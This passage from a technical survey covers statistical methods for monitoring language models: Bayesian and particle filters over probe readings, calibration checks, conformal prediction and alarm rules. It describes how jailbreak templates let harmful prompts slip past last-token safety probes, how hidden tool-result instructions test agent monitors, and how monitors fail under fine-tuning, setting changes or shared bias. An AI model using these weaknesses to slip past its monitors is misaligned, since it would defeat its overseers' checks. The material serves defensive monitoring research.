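*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) reports the most detailed test of the two-state filter. While a model is still working on a mathematics problem, the filter tries to predict whether the final answer will be correct, so its target is future behaviour. Its two states are "high reliability" and "low reliability". It updates its belief at successive points in the written solution, about 41 times per solution on the hardest problems of MATH-500, a set of competition questions.

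Song and colleagues ran the same filter on three kinds of reading. The first was a single score, such as a probe's output or the model's uncertainty about its next token. The second was a set of text markers, which are rules that detect words such as "verify", "wait" or "maybe". For the third, they sorted the model's hidden vectors into clusters and used the current cluster's number as the reading.

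To learn how often each reading occurs in each state, they labelled every part of a solution by whether its final answer was correct. A solution that goes wrong in its last line therefore counts as unreliable from the beginning. The filter can learn from these labels which signs precede failure, but not where the mistake is.

The table gives results for six of the nine combinations of model and problem set. The Brier column compares the filter with a moving average of the same score. The other columns compare the filter's AUROC with that of the best simple method, chosen from averages, recalibrated scores, other summaries and a small model given the score and text length.

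| Problems and model size | Brier, score only (negative is better) | AUROC, score only | AUROC, text markers | AUROC, hidden clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 Level 1 (easiest), 1.5B | −0.026 | −0.004 | +0.031 | +0.101 |
| MATH-500 Level 5 (hardest), 7B | −0.156 | +0.017 | +0.110 | +0.062 |
| GSM8K, 7B | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.056 | +0.077 |
| RIMO-N (olympiad problems), DeepSeek 14B | −0.163 | −0.043 | +0.030 | +0.054 |
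| AIME 2025 (a competition exam), 14B | −0.182 | −0.107 | −0.004 | −0.029 |
| MATH-500 Level 5, Qwen3-14B | −0.123 | −0.024 | −0.021 | −0.023 |

When its only input was a score, the filter had a better Brier score than the moving average in all nine settings, but it ranked solutions better than the best simple method in only one. On AIME 2025, the filter improved the Brier score by 0.182, its largest improvement, but its AUROC was 0.107 below that of the best simple method.

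These results are compatible because correcting a monitor's probabilities can leave the order of its cases unchanged. Monitors A and B in the first section differed in this way. Song and colleagues prove the general rule that no strictly increasing conversion of the scores can change the AUROC.

Much of the filter's improvement over the moving average may come from the labels it was trained on, with the filtering adding less. The filter had learned from labelled solutions what each score meant, while the moving average was still in the score's original units. A fairer baseline would learn from the same labels. When Song and colleagues compared the filter with the latest score after recalibration, the filter's advantage in Brier score was much less consistent. The filter was still better by 0.074 (95% interval 0.017 to 0.131) on the easiest MATH-500 problems, but the recalibrated scores remained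 competitive on the hardest ones.

The filter's output also needs a further conversion before it can serve as a probability of success, because being in the high-reliability state is not the same as getting the answer right. Suppose 90% of solutions in that state succeed and 20% of those in the other state do. A belief of 0.95 then implies a success probability of

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865.

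Song and colleagues derive this correction but by default use the belief itself.

Better readings improved ranking more than the filter did. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the filter scored 0.110 higher than the best simple method when it used text markers. As a stricter test, the researchers compared it with a logistic classifier trained on summaries of the same information, including the average score, the length and how often each marker had appeared. The filter's lead fell to 0.069 but was still positive in 98% of random data splits. With hidden clusters, the filter led the classifier by only 0.019 on these problems and fell behind it on RIMO-N. So in the setting with the strongest evidence for the filter, the best readings were words visible in the text.

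Song and colleagues measured the value of carrying a belief from step to step by comparing the full filter with a version that had no recursion and used only the final set of readings. The full filter had a higher AUROC in six of eight comparisons, by 0.044 to 0.204, and a lower one in the other two. Only one interval excluded zero, for a gain of 0.116 with hidden clusters on GSM8K. Filtering over time may help, but the hardest MATH-500 set has only 134 questions, too few to establish gains of this size. The last reading is also a strong baseline because a transformer can itself combine evidence from earlier tokens, so that reading already summarises the text so far.

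The headline figures use the belief at the end of each solution, when it is too late to save any computation. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, a version that combined the score with other readings had an AUROC of 0.500 after 5% of the solution, 0.586 after 25%, 0.733 after 75% and 0.786 at the end. On RIMO-N, the researchers also tested stopping solutions that looked likely to fail. This would have saved 48% to 55% of the computation used on wrong solutions, but would also have stopped 45% to 51% of the correct ones.

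To avoid relying on a single outcome, Song and colleagues then had the model complete each of 120 unfinished solutions per setting four times, and compared the filter's belief with the share of completions that were correct. The filter had a better Brier score than the original score did in all three settings. However, its beliefs correlated only weakly with how promising the solutions were (0.15, 0.07 and −0.11). In the setting with the negative correlation, the filter's Brier score was 0.247. A monitor that ignored the solutions and always gave the average success rate of 33% would have scored 0.222 or lower, which is better.

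### A particle filter for reasoning

Two states may be too few. In *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, Abbas uses three modes, called Normal, Insight and Backtrack. The model is a switching linear dynamical system, the kind that Carson and Reisizadeh fitted to hidden states, and its continuous state follows a different linear rule in each mode. The readings come from a process reward model, a separate model that gives each step of a solution one score, rather than from activations.

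An exact filter would have to track every possible sequence of modes, and with three modes there are already 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences after ten steps. An ordinary particle filter would sample both the modes and the continuous state, and would need many particles to cover the combinations. *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that samples only the modes. Given a sequence of modes, the rest of the problem is linear, and a Kalman filter solves it exactly. Each particle therefore stores one sampled sequence of modes and runs its own Kalman filter. The paper shows that this gives more accurate estimates than a standard particle filter.

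For example, take two particles with equal weight. One represents the model in Normal mode and predicts a score of 0.80 for the next step. The other represents it in Backtrack mode and predicts 0.50. Both predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the grading model then gives the step 0.55, that score is about 20 times as probable under the Backtrack particle, so the weights become 0.05 and 0.95. A single very low score can therefore be enough for the filter to indicate that the model has changed course, whereas a moving average would fall only gradually.

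On GSM8K, Abbas reports that the particle filter had an AUROC of 0.850, comparable to strong simpler methods, but was better calibrated. Expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. If solutions that a monitor rates at about 0.9 are correct 60% of the time, that group contributes a gap of 0.3. The particle filter's error was 0.111, compared with 0.305 for a plain average of the process reward scores and 0.311 for an exponential moving average. Those two averages were the strongest methods for ranking.

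The filter could also produce a verdict early, on average 12% of the steps before the end (three steps in a 25-step solution), without losing accuracy. On MATH, a harder set, it had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, 0.607. This measure puts more emphasis than AUROC on whether flagged cases are real. The filter was again far better calibrated than the averages.

The doubt about Song and colleagues' Brier scores applies here too. A process reward score grades a single step, so the average of these scores need not equal the probability that the final answer is right. A developer with a few hundred labelled solutions could fit a curve that converts averages into probabilities without changing their ranking, and this could remove much of the gap. The result would be more impressive if the particle filter still outperformed averages converted this way. It would also be more relevant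 to monitoring if the three modes corresponded to something in the model's activations, which process reward scores can't establish.

*Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, by Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, applies a related method to finished solutions. It treats the correctness of each step as the hidden state and a confidence score for each step as the reading. On MATH and GSM8K, its calibration error was 76% lower than that of the best rule-of-thumb method. Using the estimates to decide where the model should reconsider its work raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points but doubled the number of tokens used.

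The model of Saravanakumar and colleagues accounts for early errors that make later steps unreliable. A step can look sound by itself and still build on a mistake, which an average of separate confidence scores would miss. But their method is a smoother, which judges each step using later ones too, so the 76% doesn't measure how well a filter would do at runtime, when the later steps aren't available.

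### Jailbreaks that a last-token probe misses

The experiments so far concerned mistakes in mathematics. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) applied hidden Markov models, the family that includes the two-state filter, to activations in a safety problem. A common kind of safety probe reads only the last token of a prompt, just before the model replies. Doda tested such probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests. When the same requests were placed in jailbreak templates (role plays and other framings meant to get past a model's safeguards), the probes caught 72% on Llama-3.1-8B, 87% on Mistral-7B and 64% on OLMo3-7B.

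Doda could locate the original request inside 279 of the missed prompts. In all of them, the same probe gave a high score on the request's own tokens, but the score had dropped by the last token of the prompt. Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged all the jailbreaks, but it also flagged every prompt in XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Doda instead modeled the whole sequence of hidden vectors. After reducing each vector to 64 numbers, Doda fitted one two-state hidden Markov model to harmful prompts and another to benign ones. The filter classifies a new prompt as harmful if the first model gives its sequence a sufficiently higher probability per token than the second.

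The two-state filter already computes such probabilities in each update. In the worked example, the denominator of the first update, 0.154, was the probability the filter had given to an alarm. The denominator for the second alarm was 0.295, so the probability of both alarms is 0.154 × 0.295 = 0.045. A monitor can run two filters side by side, multiply each filter's probabilities as tokens arrive, and compare the products.

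| Model | Jailbreaks missed by the last-token probe | Of these, caught by the sequence method | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged: last-token probe | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged: sequence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 250 | 236 | 23% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 118 | 106 | 32.5% | 15% |
| OLMo3-7B | 328 | 310 | 36% | 6% |

Although Doda fitted the sequence method and set its threshold on plain prompts only, it caught 94% of the missed jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms than the probe. This is the best result for a sequence model in this section, but it is hard to attribute to the modelling of time, because the method also uses different directions in the activations than the probe does. In the three models, the probe's directions contained 2% to 4% of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and benign prompts, while the sequence method's 64 directions contained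 12% to 34%. An average over tokens along those 64 directions might have caught many of the same prompts, and Doda's comparisons with the last token and the maximum don't rule this out.

The harmless test prompts were also not wrapped in jailbreak templates, so the method may have reacted partly to the templates or to prompt length. A fairer test would put harmless requests inside the same templates. Doda lists jailbreaks of controlled length as future work and presents the method as a diagnostic, not a finished detector. The method reads the hidden state at every token of the user's message, so it infers a label for the prompt rather than filling in missing activations.

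### Probe scores over a whole chain of reasoning

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked a probe's readings through the reasoning that a model writes before its reply, to predict whether the reply would be harmful. They tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Reading the reasoning isn't always enough, since in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning looked safe but the reply was harmful.

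A probe that read one token at a time was too erratic to follow, as its estimate changed by 0.26 on average from each token to the next. Combining information from all tokens so far worked much better. Averaged over the seven models and four kinds of training data, AUROC was 0.720 for the last token, 0.913 for an average over tokens, and 0.925 for the best method, a maximum that keeps the strongest value of each learned feature. The conference abstract of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, which covers four models, reports that averaging gave near-random results, but the longer version with seven models no longer supports this.

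The average became slow to respond as the reasoning got longer, a drawback for live monitoring, because each new token changed it less. The average is the Q = 0 case above, in which the filter treats the property as constant. An exponential moving average would keep responding but would be noisier.

The researchers then computed features of the whole sequence of probe scores, such as its trend, its variability and how long it stayed high, and trained a second classifier on them. When the original probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. The largest gains came when they applied a probe to a dataset it had not been trained on. With Gemma-4-12B on the Aegis dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.307 to 0.802, and to 0.933 when the second classifier was also trained on Aegis examples.

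Part of that gain requires no information about time, since reversing the original probe's scores would have raised its AUROC from 0.307 to 0.693. Where the probe transferred well, the features added little by themselves. With Qwen3-4B on Aegis, the original probe scored 0.875 and the second classifier scored 0.863. The second classifier reached 0.932 only when its training included Aegis examples.

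The most important cases for safety are those in which harmless-looking reasoning precedes a harmful reply. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the original probe and the second classifier each caught roughly 40% of these cases. The second classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Chrabąszcz and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a monitor should combine readings over time, but much weaker evidence that it needs an elaborate method to do so.

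### Correcting the activations themselves

These methods all estimate a label, a mode or a probability of success. *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* comes closer to full data assimilation because its method would use each token to correct an estimate of the activation vector itself.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, to which the current estimate gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second word appears. Coding the outcome as (0, 1, 0) gives an innovation of

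(0, 1, 0) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1).

A Kalman gain converts this into a change in the hidden vector, which affects the tokens that follow. The conversion from activations to probabilities isn't linear, so the method approximates it as linear around the current estimate.

The language test of this idea used a 6-layer transformer with 512 numbers per vector, trained on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. On ordinary text its perplexity was 88.4, against 88.7 for the same kind of model trained with Adam, a standard method. On text with missing tokens and an altered vocabulary, it was 98.2 against 110.3. But the model with corrected activations was also trained differently, with Kalman-style updates to its weights, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from correcting activations. The paper leaves larger language models to future work, and its experiments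 measured prediction, memory of earlier tasks and classification, but not monitoring.

Applying the method to a model's own output also raises a conceptual problem. During ordinary generation, the software already has the exact activations and picks each token at random from the probabilities they imply, so the token adds no information about those activations. In the experiment, the tokens came from existing text, so a surprising token did provide information about how that text was likely to continue.

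A monitor with a surrogate would be in a similar position. If the real model writes a token to which the surrogate gave a low probability, the surrogate's estimate of the hidden state is more likely to be wrong, and the innovation indicates which way to correct it. Each correction would be small, though, because a token to which the surrogate gave a probability of 0.5 supplies one bit of information, while the vector to be corrected may have thousands of entries. The monitor would probably need probe readings as well.

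## Can the stated uncertainty be trusted?

A filter reports a variance with each estimate, but a linear Kalman filter computes that variance from A, H, Q and R alone, without using the readings. If the designer sets R too low, the monitor will therefore report a small uncertainty in every conversation, including those where its forecasts are failing.

The two-state filter's belief does change with its readings, but its four assumed probabilities determine how. With either filter, someone has to check the stated uncertainty against real errors.

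### Checks that forecasters use

The simplest check compares each innovation with the size the filter expected. If d is the innovation and S = H P_f Hᵀ + R is its stated variance, the normalised squared innovation is

dᵀ S⁻¹ d,

which for a single sensor is d²/S. In the worked example the innovation was 1 and its variance 4, which gives 0.25. One value means little, but the average over many readings should be close to 1 per sensor. As *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains, a higher average indicates an overconfident or biased filter, and a lower one indicates a filter that is too cautious. With 100 readings from one sensor, the average for a well-tuned filter should fall between about 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of cases.

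For a language model, the reading would be a probe's raw score. Suppose the surrogate predicts a score of 1.0, the innovation has a predicted standard deviation of 0.5, and the probe reads 2.0. The innovation is then 1.0, or two standard deviations, so its normalised square is 4. If the average over a whole conversation is also 4, the innovations are typically twice as large as the monitor's stated uncertainty implies.

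This check needs only the readings, so a monitor can run it live. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) contrasts it with a similar check on the state estimate's error, which requires knowing the true state. Developers of language models should run both checks on recorded test conversations, because innovations can look normal even when the estimate is wrong about parts of the state the probes don't read.

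The filter with the wrong-sign covariance, for example, lowered its velocity estimate when it should have raised it. The innovation's variance is 4 with either sign, so the check doesn't detect the mistake at that step. If the rest of the model is correct, the mistake shows at the next reading, when the filter predicts an innovation variance of 2.75 but the actual variance is 5.75, so the normalised square averages 2.1. If velocity had no effect on position, the check would never reveal the mistake.

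Some filters discard readings far from the forecast, on the assumption that the sensor has malfunctioned. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns that the average normalised square of the remaining innovations can't be interpreted in the usual way. Suppose the true standard deviation of the innovations is 1.5 times the stated one. The average over all readings should be 2.25. If the filter discards everything more than two stated standard deviations from the forecast, the average of the rest is about 1.05, close to the ideal value of 1. An engineer could still notice that the filter was discarding 18% of its readings, when a correct filter would discard about 5%.

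Ensembles allow two further checks. First, over many forecasts, the average variance of the runs should roughly match the average squared error of their mean, after subtracting sensor noise from the error. Suppose the surrogate's runs predict a probe's score with an average variance of 0.1, the probe's noise variance is 0.1, and the average squared error is 0.5. Noise explains 0.1 of the error, and the remaining 0.4 is four times the runs' variance, so the runs should be about twice as far apart.

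The other check is the rank histogram. The engineer takes the scores predicted by nine runs, adds simulated sensor noise to each and sorts them. This leaves ten slots for the probe's actual score, from below all nine to above all nine. If the runs represent the uncertainty correctly, each slot receives about 10% of the actual scores over many conversations, so the histogram is flat. Too many actual scores fall in the two end slots if the runs are too close together, and too many fall in the middle if they are too far apart. If the runs are biased, the histogram is lopsided. However, nine scores picked at random from past conversations would also give a flat histogram, although they contain no information about the current conversation.

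### Readings that repeat each other

In the two-alarm example, the belief that the model was unsafe rose to 0.79 because the filter treated the second alarm as new evidence. Suppose instead that the second alarm repeats the first, perhaps because both readings respond to the same suspicious phrase. It would then sound whether or not the model was unsafe, so the belief should stay at its forecast value of about 0.39.

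Even partial repetition makes a second alarm weaker evidence. If half of all second readings copy the first and half are fresh, the probability that a second alarm follows a first is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 when the model is unsafe and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 when it is safe. The second alarm should then multiply the odds by 1.45 instead of 6, and the belief should rise only to 0.48.

The same problem affects averages. If each reading's error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, and the correlation fades geometrically, 100 readings contain about as much information as six independent ones. A monitor that assumed independence would report a standard error less than a quarter of the real one. Neighbouring tokens share almost all their context, so strong correlations are plausible, and developers can measure them on labelled test runs. They can then take readings further apart or, as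 with Quemy's correlated errors across layers, add the persistent part of the error to the state. At runtime, they can check whether one innovation helps to predict the next, which shouldn't happen in a well-tuned filter.

### Errors that all readings share

Suppose every probe reading is 0.2 too high and also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 100 readings reduces the stated standard error from 0.5 to 0.05, but the bias is still 0.2. With one reading, the monitor's 95% interval contains the true value 93% of the time, because the noise is much larger than the bias. With 100 readings, the interval contains the true value only about 2% of the time.

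The innovations don't reveal a constant bias. If every reading is 0.2 too high, the filter's estimate eventually is too, so it predicts the biased readings correctly and the average innovation is zero. To find the bias, the developer needs cases with known true values or another sensor without the same bias.

Adding more probes helps only if their errors differ. Jayabahu's "truth" probes, trained only on conversations with allies, ranked the true bit almost perfectly backwards in conversations with rivals. Averaging several such probes would have increased a monitor's confidence in the wrong answer.

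### What fills the gaps

If no reading is correlated with some part of the state, the gain for that part is zero and its estimate is just the forecast. If there are no informative readings at any step, the forecast depends entirely on the prior, which comes from the designer's assumptions or the training data. A correct filter shows this with a large variance. The risk is that a monitor presents the prior as if it were a measurement.

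Even a conventional filter can be overconfident. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) studies robots that map their surroundings while working out their own position. It describes a typical cause of this overconfidence, which is that the computed uncertainty shrinks in a direction the sensors can't observe.

Learned methods can make the gaps harder to notice. Penny (2026) called this the "Hallucination Trap" in *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution*, a machine-learning workshop talk. A simple method from 1959 filled unobserved areas with a smooth average, so a forecaster could see that detail was missing. A network that turns observations directly into a full weather map can fill the same areas with sharp features resembling past weather. Penny argued that generative models can reproduce the right amount of fine detail while its location remains a guess.

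A generative model can produce many versions of the missing part, but Penny argued that the differences between them don't measure the uncertainty in today's forecast, because they reflect the variety in the training data rather than the errors growing in that forecast. In the talk, Penny supported this with evidence that learned models respond wrongly to small perturbations, but didn't measure how often invented features mislead a forecast.

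This concern is especially strong for a safety monitor, because a generative model trained on ordinary conversations would tend to fill unread activations with ordinary values. If a dangerous state appeared in one training conversation in 10,000, and the readings contained no sign of it, the best possible model would give it a probability of 0.0001. That probability would be right on average but wouldn't help the monitor detect the dangerous state when it occurred. Developers should therefore test such a model by hiding activations from unusual conversations, including ones with planted bad behaviour, and counting how often the real values fall within the stated range.

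### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses cases with known outcomes to measure how wrong a predictor tends to be, so it doesn't require a correct model of the dynamics or the noise. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Suppose a probe predicts whether a model will refuse a request, and a developer knows the outcome of n = 99 requests that weren't used in training.

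1. The developer scores each request as 1 minus the probability that the probe gave to the true outcome, so a high score means a bad prediction.
2. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the tolerated error rate. With α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new request, the monitor lists every outcome whose score would not exceed the threshold.

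If the threshold is 0.7, an outcome is included in the list when the probe gives it a probability of at least 0.3. When the probe gives refusal a probability of 0.9, the list contains only refusal. When it gives 0.65 to refusal and 0.35 to compliance, the list contains both, so the monitor has no single prediction.

If the new request comes from the same source as the other 99, the list contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 90%. This is because the new request's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are at or below the threshold. The argument works for any probe, although a poor one produces longer lists.

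The guarantee holds on average over requests, but not necessarily for each one. If 5% of requests are harmful, a monitor that always listed only "harmless" would be right 95% of the time and would satisfy a 90% guarantee while missing every harmful request. Calibrating harmful and harmless requests separately solves this if there are enough examples of each. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a set of 99 requests, the actual rate at which the monitor is right typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

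Ashok and May tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B that read layer 18 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They chose the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on held-out data were correct, instead of using the standard procedure. The system used the probe's prediction when its confidence was above the threshold and otherwise ran the model as usual.

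The probes made confident predictions about whether the model would refuse to answer for more than 15% of cases in one dataset, 44% in another and 83% in a set of malicious and benign requests. These predictions were correct more than 90% of the time. The probes were worse at predicting whether the model would follow a required JSON format. They made no confident predictions on one of the three datasets, and their accuracy on the other two was as low as 84%.

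The theorem doesn't rule out such a shortfall. It covers all requests, whereas Ashok and May's rule concerns accuracy among only the confident predictions. They also used the same data to choose the threshold and to estimate that accuracy. If only ten held-out cases are above a threshold, a probe that is really 75% accurate will get at least nine right about a quarter of the time.

### When the guarantee no longer applies

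The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means reordering the calibration cases and the new case wouldn't change their joint probability. Tokens violate this because each depends on the ones before it. A thousand tokens from ten old conversations are much more similar to each other than to a token from a new conversation, so they can't count as a thousand calibration cases. The usual remedy is to use one score per conversation, such as the highest probe reading, which leaves only ten cases.

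Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident that at most 5% of safe cases will trigger an alarm. If the threshold is the highest score among m safe cases, the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only when all m scores are below the level that 5% of safe cases exceed. The probability of this is 0.95^m, which first drops below 0.05 at m = 59. For a 10% false-alarm rate, the minimum is 29. In one test on web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent groups of safe cases for calibration, so the procedure set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

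Changes in use also break exchangeability. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several, including users who adapt to earlier replies, document sources that change, tools that create feedback loops, and model updates.

Even a change of settings can make the stated uncertainty unreliable. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the weights and questions the same but varied the sampling temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. They applied conformal prediction to the answer probabilities of eight small models to produce lists of answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the lists included the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration and use had the same settings. When only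 the calibration settings differed, the average fell to 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%. Other combinations did less harm, and some made the lists longer than necessary.

Temperature has this effect because it rescales the probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5, for example, changes the probabilities of three answers from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. A minimum probability of 0.15 would then exclude the second answer. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate separately for every setting and use the most permissive threshold, which restores the guarantee for those settings but produces longer lists. A probe would avoid the direct effect of temperature, because temperature is applied after the last layer and doesn't change the activations for a given text.

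Online versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive. For a 10% target error rate, the monitor could loosen its threshold by 0.9 of a small step after each error and tighten it by 0.1 of a step after each success. The adjustments cancel only when one prediction in ten is wrong. This works even if usage changes, but it controls only the long-run average error rate. It also requires someone to learn the outcomes, which is impossible for replies that the monitor stops.

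### Probes on unfamiliar data

Training a probe for calibration helps, but the benefit may not carry over to new data. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to estimate whether an AI judge had correctly picked the better of two answers, using the Brier score as the loss. The table gives the range of expected calibration error across six judges (lower is better).

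| Test | Probe | Confidence stated by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness (similar to the training data) | 0.018–0.075 | 0.074–0.213 |
| JudgeBench (new) | 0.048–0.135 | 0.107–0.263 |
| RewardBench (new and easier) | 0.067–0.190 | 0.007–0.078 |

On RewardBench, the judges were right more often than on the probes' training data, so the probes underestimated the judges' accuracy. The judges tended to state high confidence everywhere, which happened to be accurate on this easy test. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is desirable in safety-critical uses, but a probe trained on easy cases could overestimate accuracy on hard ones.

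If only the frequency of each outcome has changed since training, a developer can correct the probabilities by multiplying the odds by a constant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes this correction as a shift in the log-odds. Suppose half of the training prompts were harmful, but only 1% of prompts are harmful in use. The constant is then 1/99, so a predicted probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9, becomes about 0.08. This assumes that the harmful prompts in use resemble the harmful ones in the training data, and that the harmless prompts resemble the harmless ones.

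If the mix of prompts has changed but each prompt's chance of being harmful has not, the developer can use a different correction, giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble current use. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that the calibration data must also cover the new cases. Neither correction would work for an attack unlike anything in that data.

Otherwise, the developer needs new labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making models, reports that Li and Yang recovered most of the lost calibration with as few as 50 labelled examples. That may be enough for common outcomes, but if 1% of prompts are harmful, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none.

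Recalibrating stated confidence on familiar data does not guarantee that it will be accurate on unfamiliar data. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. It was competitive on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data its calibration error was more than twice that of a method that trained the model to state confidence based on a probe. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence probes carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently to other domains. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that long contexts and multi-turn conversations are also difficult for probes.

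Updating the model can also make a probe unreliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of safety probe on two models and kept the probes fixed while changing the models. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of comparisons, but fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, so developers should recheck every probe after fine-tuning. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without any new labels. Duan judged damage and repair by AUROC, which measures only how well a probe ranks examples, so thresholds need a separate check.

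Two studies tested whether calibrated alarm rates hold on new tasks. Gao monitored an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B that encountered malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Each case included up to ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Thresholds intended to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new user tasks. For the main probe, Gao calculated that chance alone would produce a rate this high less than 0.2% of the time, so the new tasks evidently differed from the calibration tasks.

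Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, predicted failures in models that control robots. Their method was calibrated to meet targets for both false alarms and missed failures, and it set no threshold if it couldn't meet both. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every run that had a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of the runs that had a threshold, depending on the target, compared with at most 21% for standard conformal methods. The method set no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, so some of this advantage may come from leaving out difficult cases.

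A monitor can also meet its false-alarm target by never raising an alarm, which makes it useless. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which predicts failures from the records of AI agents, set its thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate. In 25 of 48 runs, the monitor raised no alarms.

### What each method promises

Bayesian filters and conformal prediction give different kinds of guarantee.

| | Bayesian filter | Conformal prediction |
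|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "90%" | The probability given this conversation's readings | The success rate over many conversations |
| Main assumption | The prior, dynamics and sensor model are correct | Calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable |
| What it can cover | Any variable in the state, including unread ones | Anything with known true values in the calibration cases |
| Effect of a poor predictor | The stated probabilities may be wrong | The lists or intervals get longer |

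The filter's guarantee is more useful than conformal prediction's for deciding whether to stop a particular conversation, but harder to justify because a language model's dynamics are only approximately known. A developer can combine the two methods by running the filter first and then using conformal prediction to correct the width of its intervals. To do this, the developer takes one estimate from each of 99 recorded conversations, divides its absolute error by the filter's standard deviation for that estimate, and finds the 90th smallest ratio.

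In the example with the biased probe, the stated standard deviation was 0.05 and the errors were centred on 0.2, so this ratio would be about 5.3. An interval of ±0.26 around each estimate would contain the true value about 90% of the time in similar conversations. The developer would also see that almost all the errors had the same sign, and could subtract the bias.

This combination would work for unread activations, whose true values developers can record, and for behaviour that someone can check afterwards. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, so researchers must score it against a target that does. Calibrating estimates of intent would require the labels that Smith and colleagues found lacking, so developers would have no reliable way to check a monitor's stated probability that a model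 intends to deceive.

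## When should the monitor raise an alarm?

A monitor gets a new score at every step and needs a rule for when to interrupt the model. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, but its false alarms add up over a long run. If 1% of harmless tokens scored above the threshold and the scores were independent, a harmless 120-token reply would have a 70% chance of causing at least one false alarm, and a 1,000-token reply would almost always cause one. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculates that limiting false alarms to 1% of 120-token replies requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per token. Neighbouring scores are correlated, which slows the build-up, but an agent that works for hours can still trigger many false alarms.

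### Adding up evidence

Instead of judging each score separately, a monitor can combine them. In the example of the two-state filter, a probe alarm multiplied the odds that the model was unsafe by 6, and silence multiplied them by 4/9. If the model is safe throughout, the average factor is

0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 1,

so the running product of the factors has no tendency to grow. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses this property to check text for a hidden statistical mark at every token. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that such a product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the text is. For a 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would wait until the product reached 100, which takes three probe alarms in a row (6³ = 216).

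The drawback is that a long quiet period makes the monitor slower to react. After 20 silent readings, the product is about 0.0000001, and it would take 12 probe alarms in a row to raise it to 100. A model that behaved well for an hour and then became unsafe could do a lot of damage before the product got that high.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, limits this credit:

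G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + evidence − allowance).

G starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when G passes a limit. Subtracting the allowance makes G tend to fall while readings are normal, and taking the maximum keeps it from falling below 0. The best evidence to use is the logarithm of the factors above, which is +1.79 for a probe alarm and −0.81 for silence, and it needs no separate allowance. For raw scores, the textbook allowance is halfway between the average safe score and the average unsafe score.

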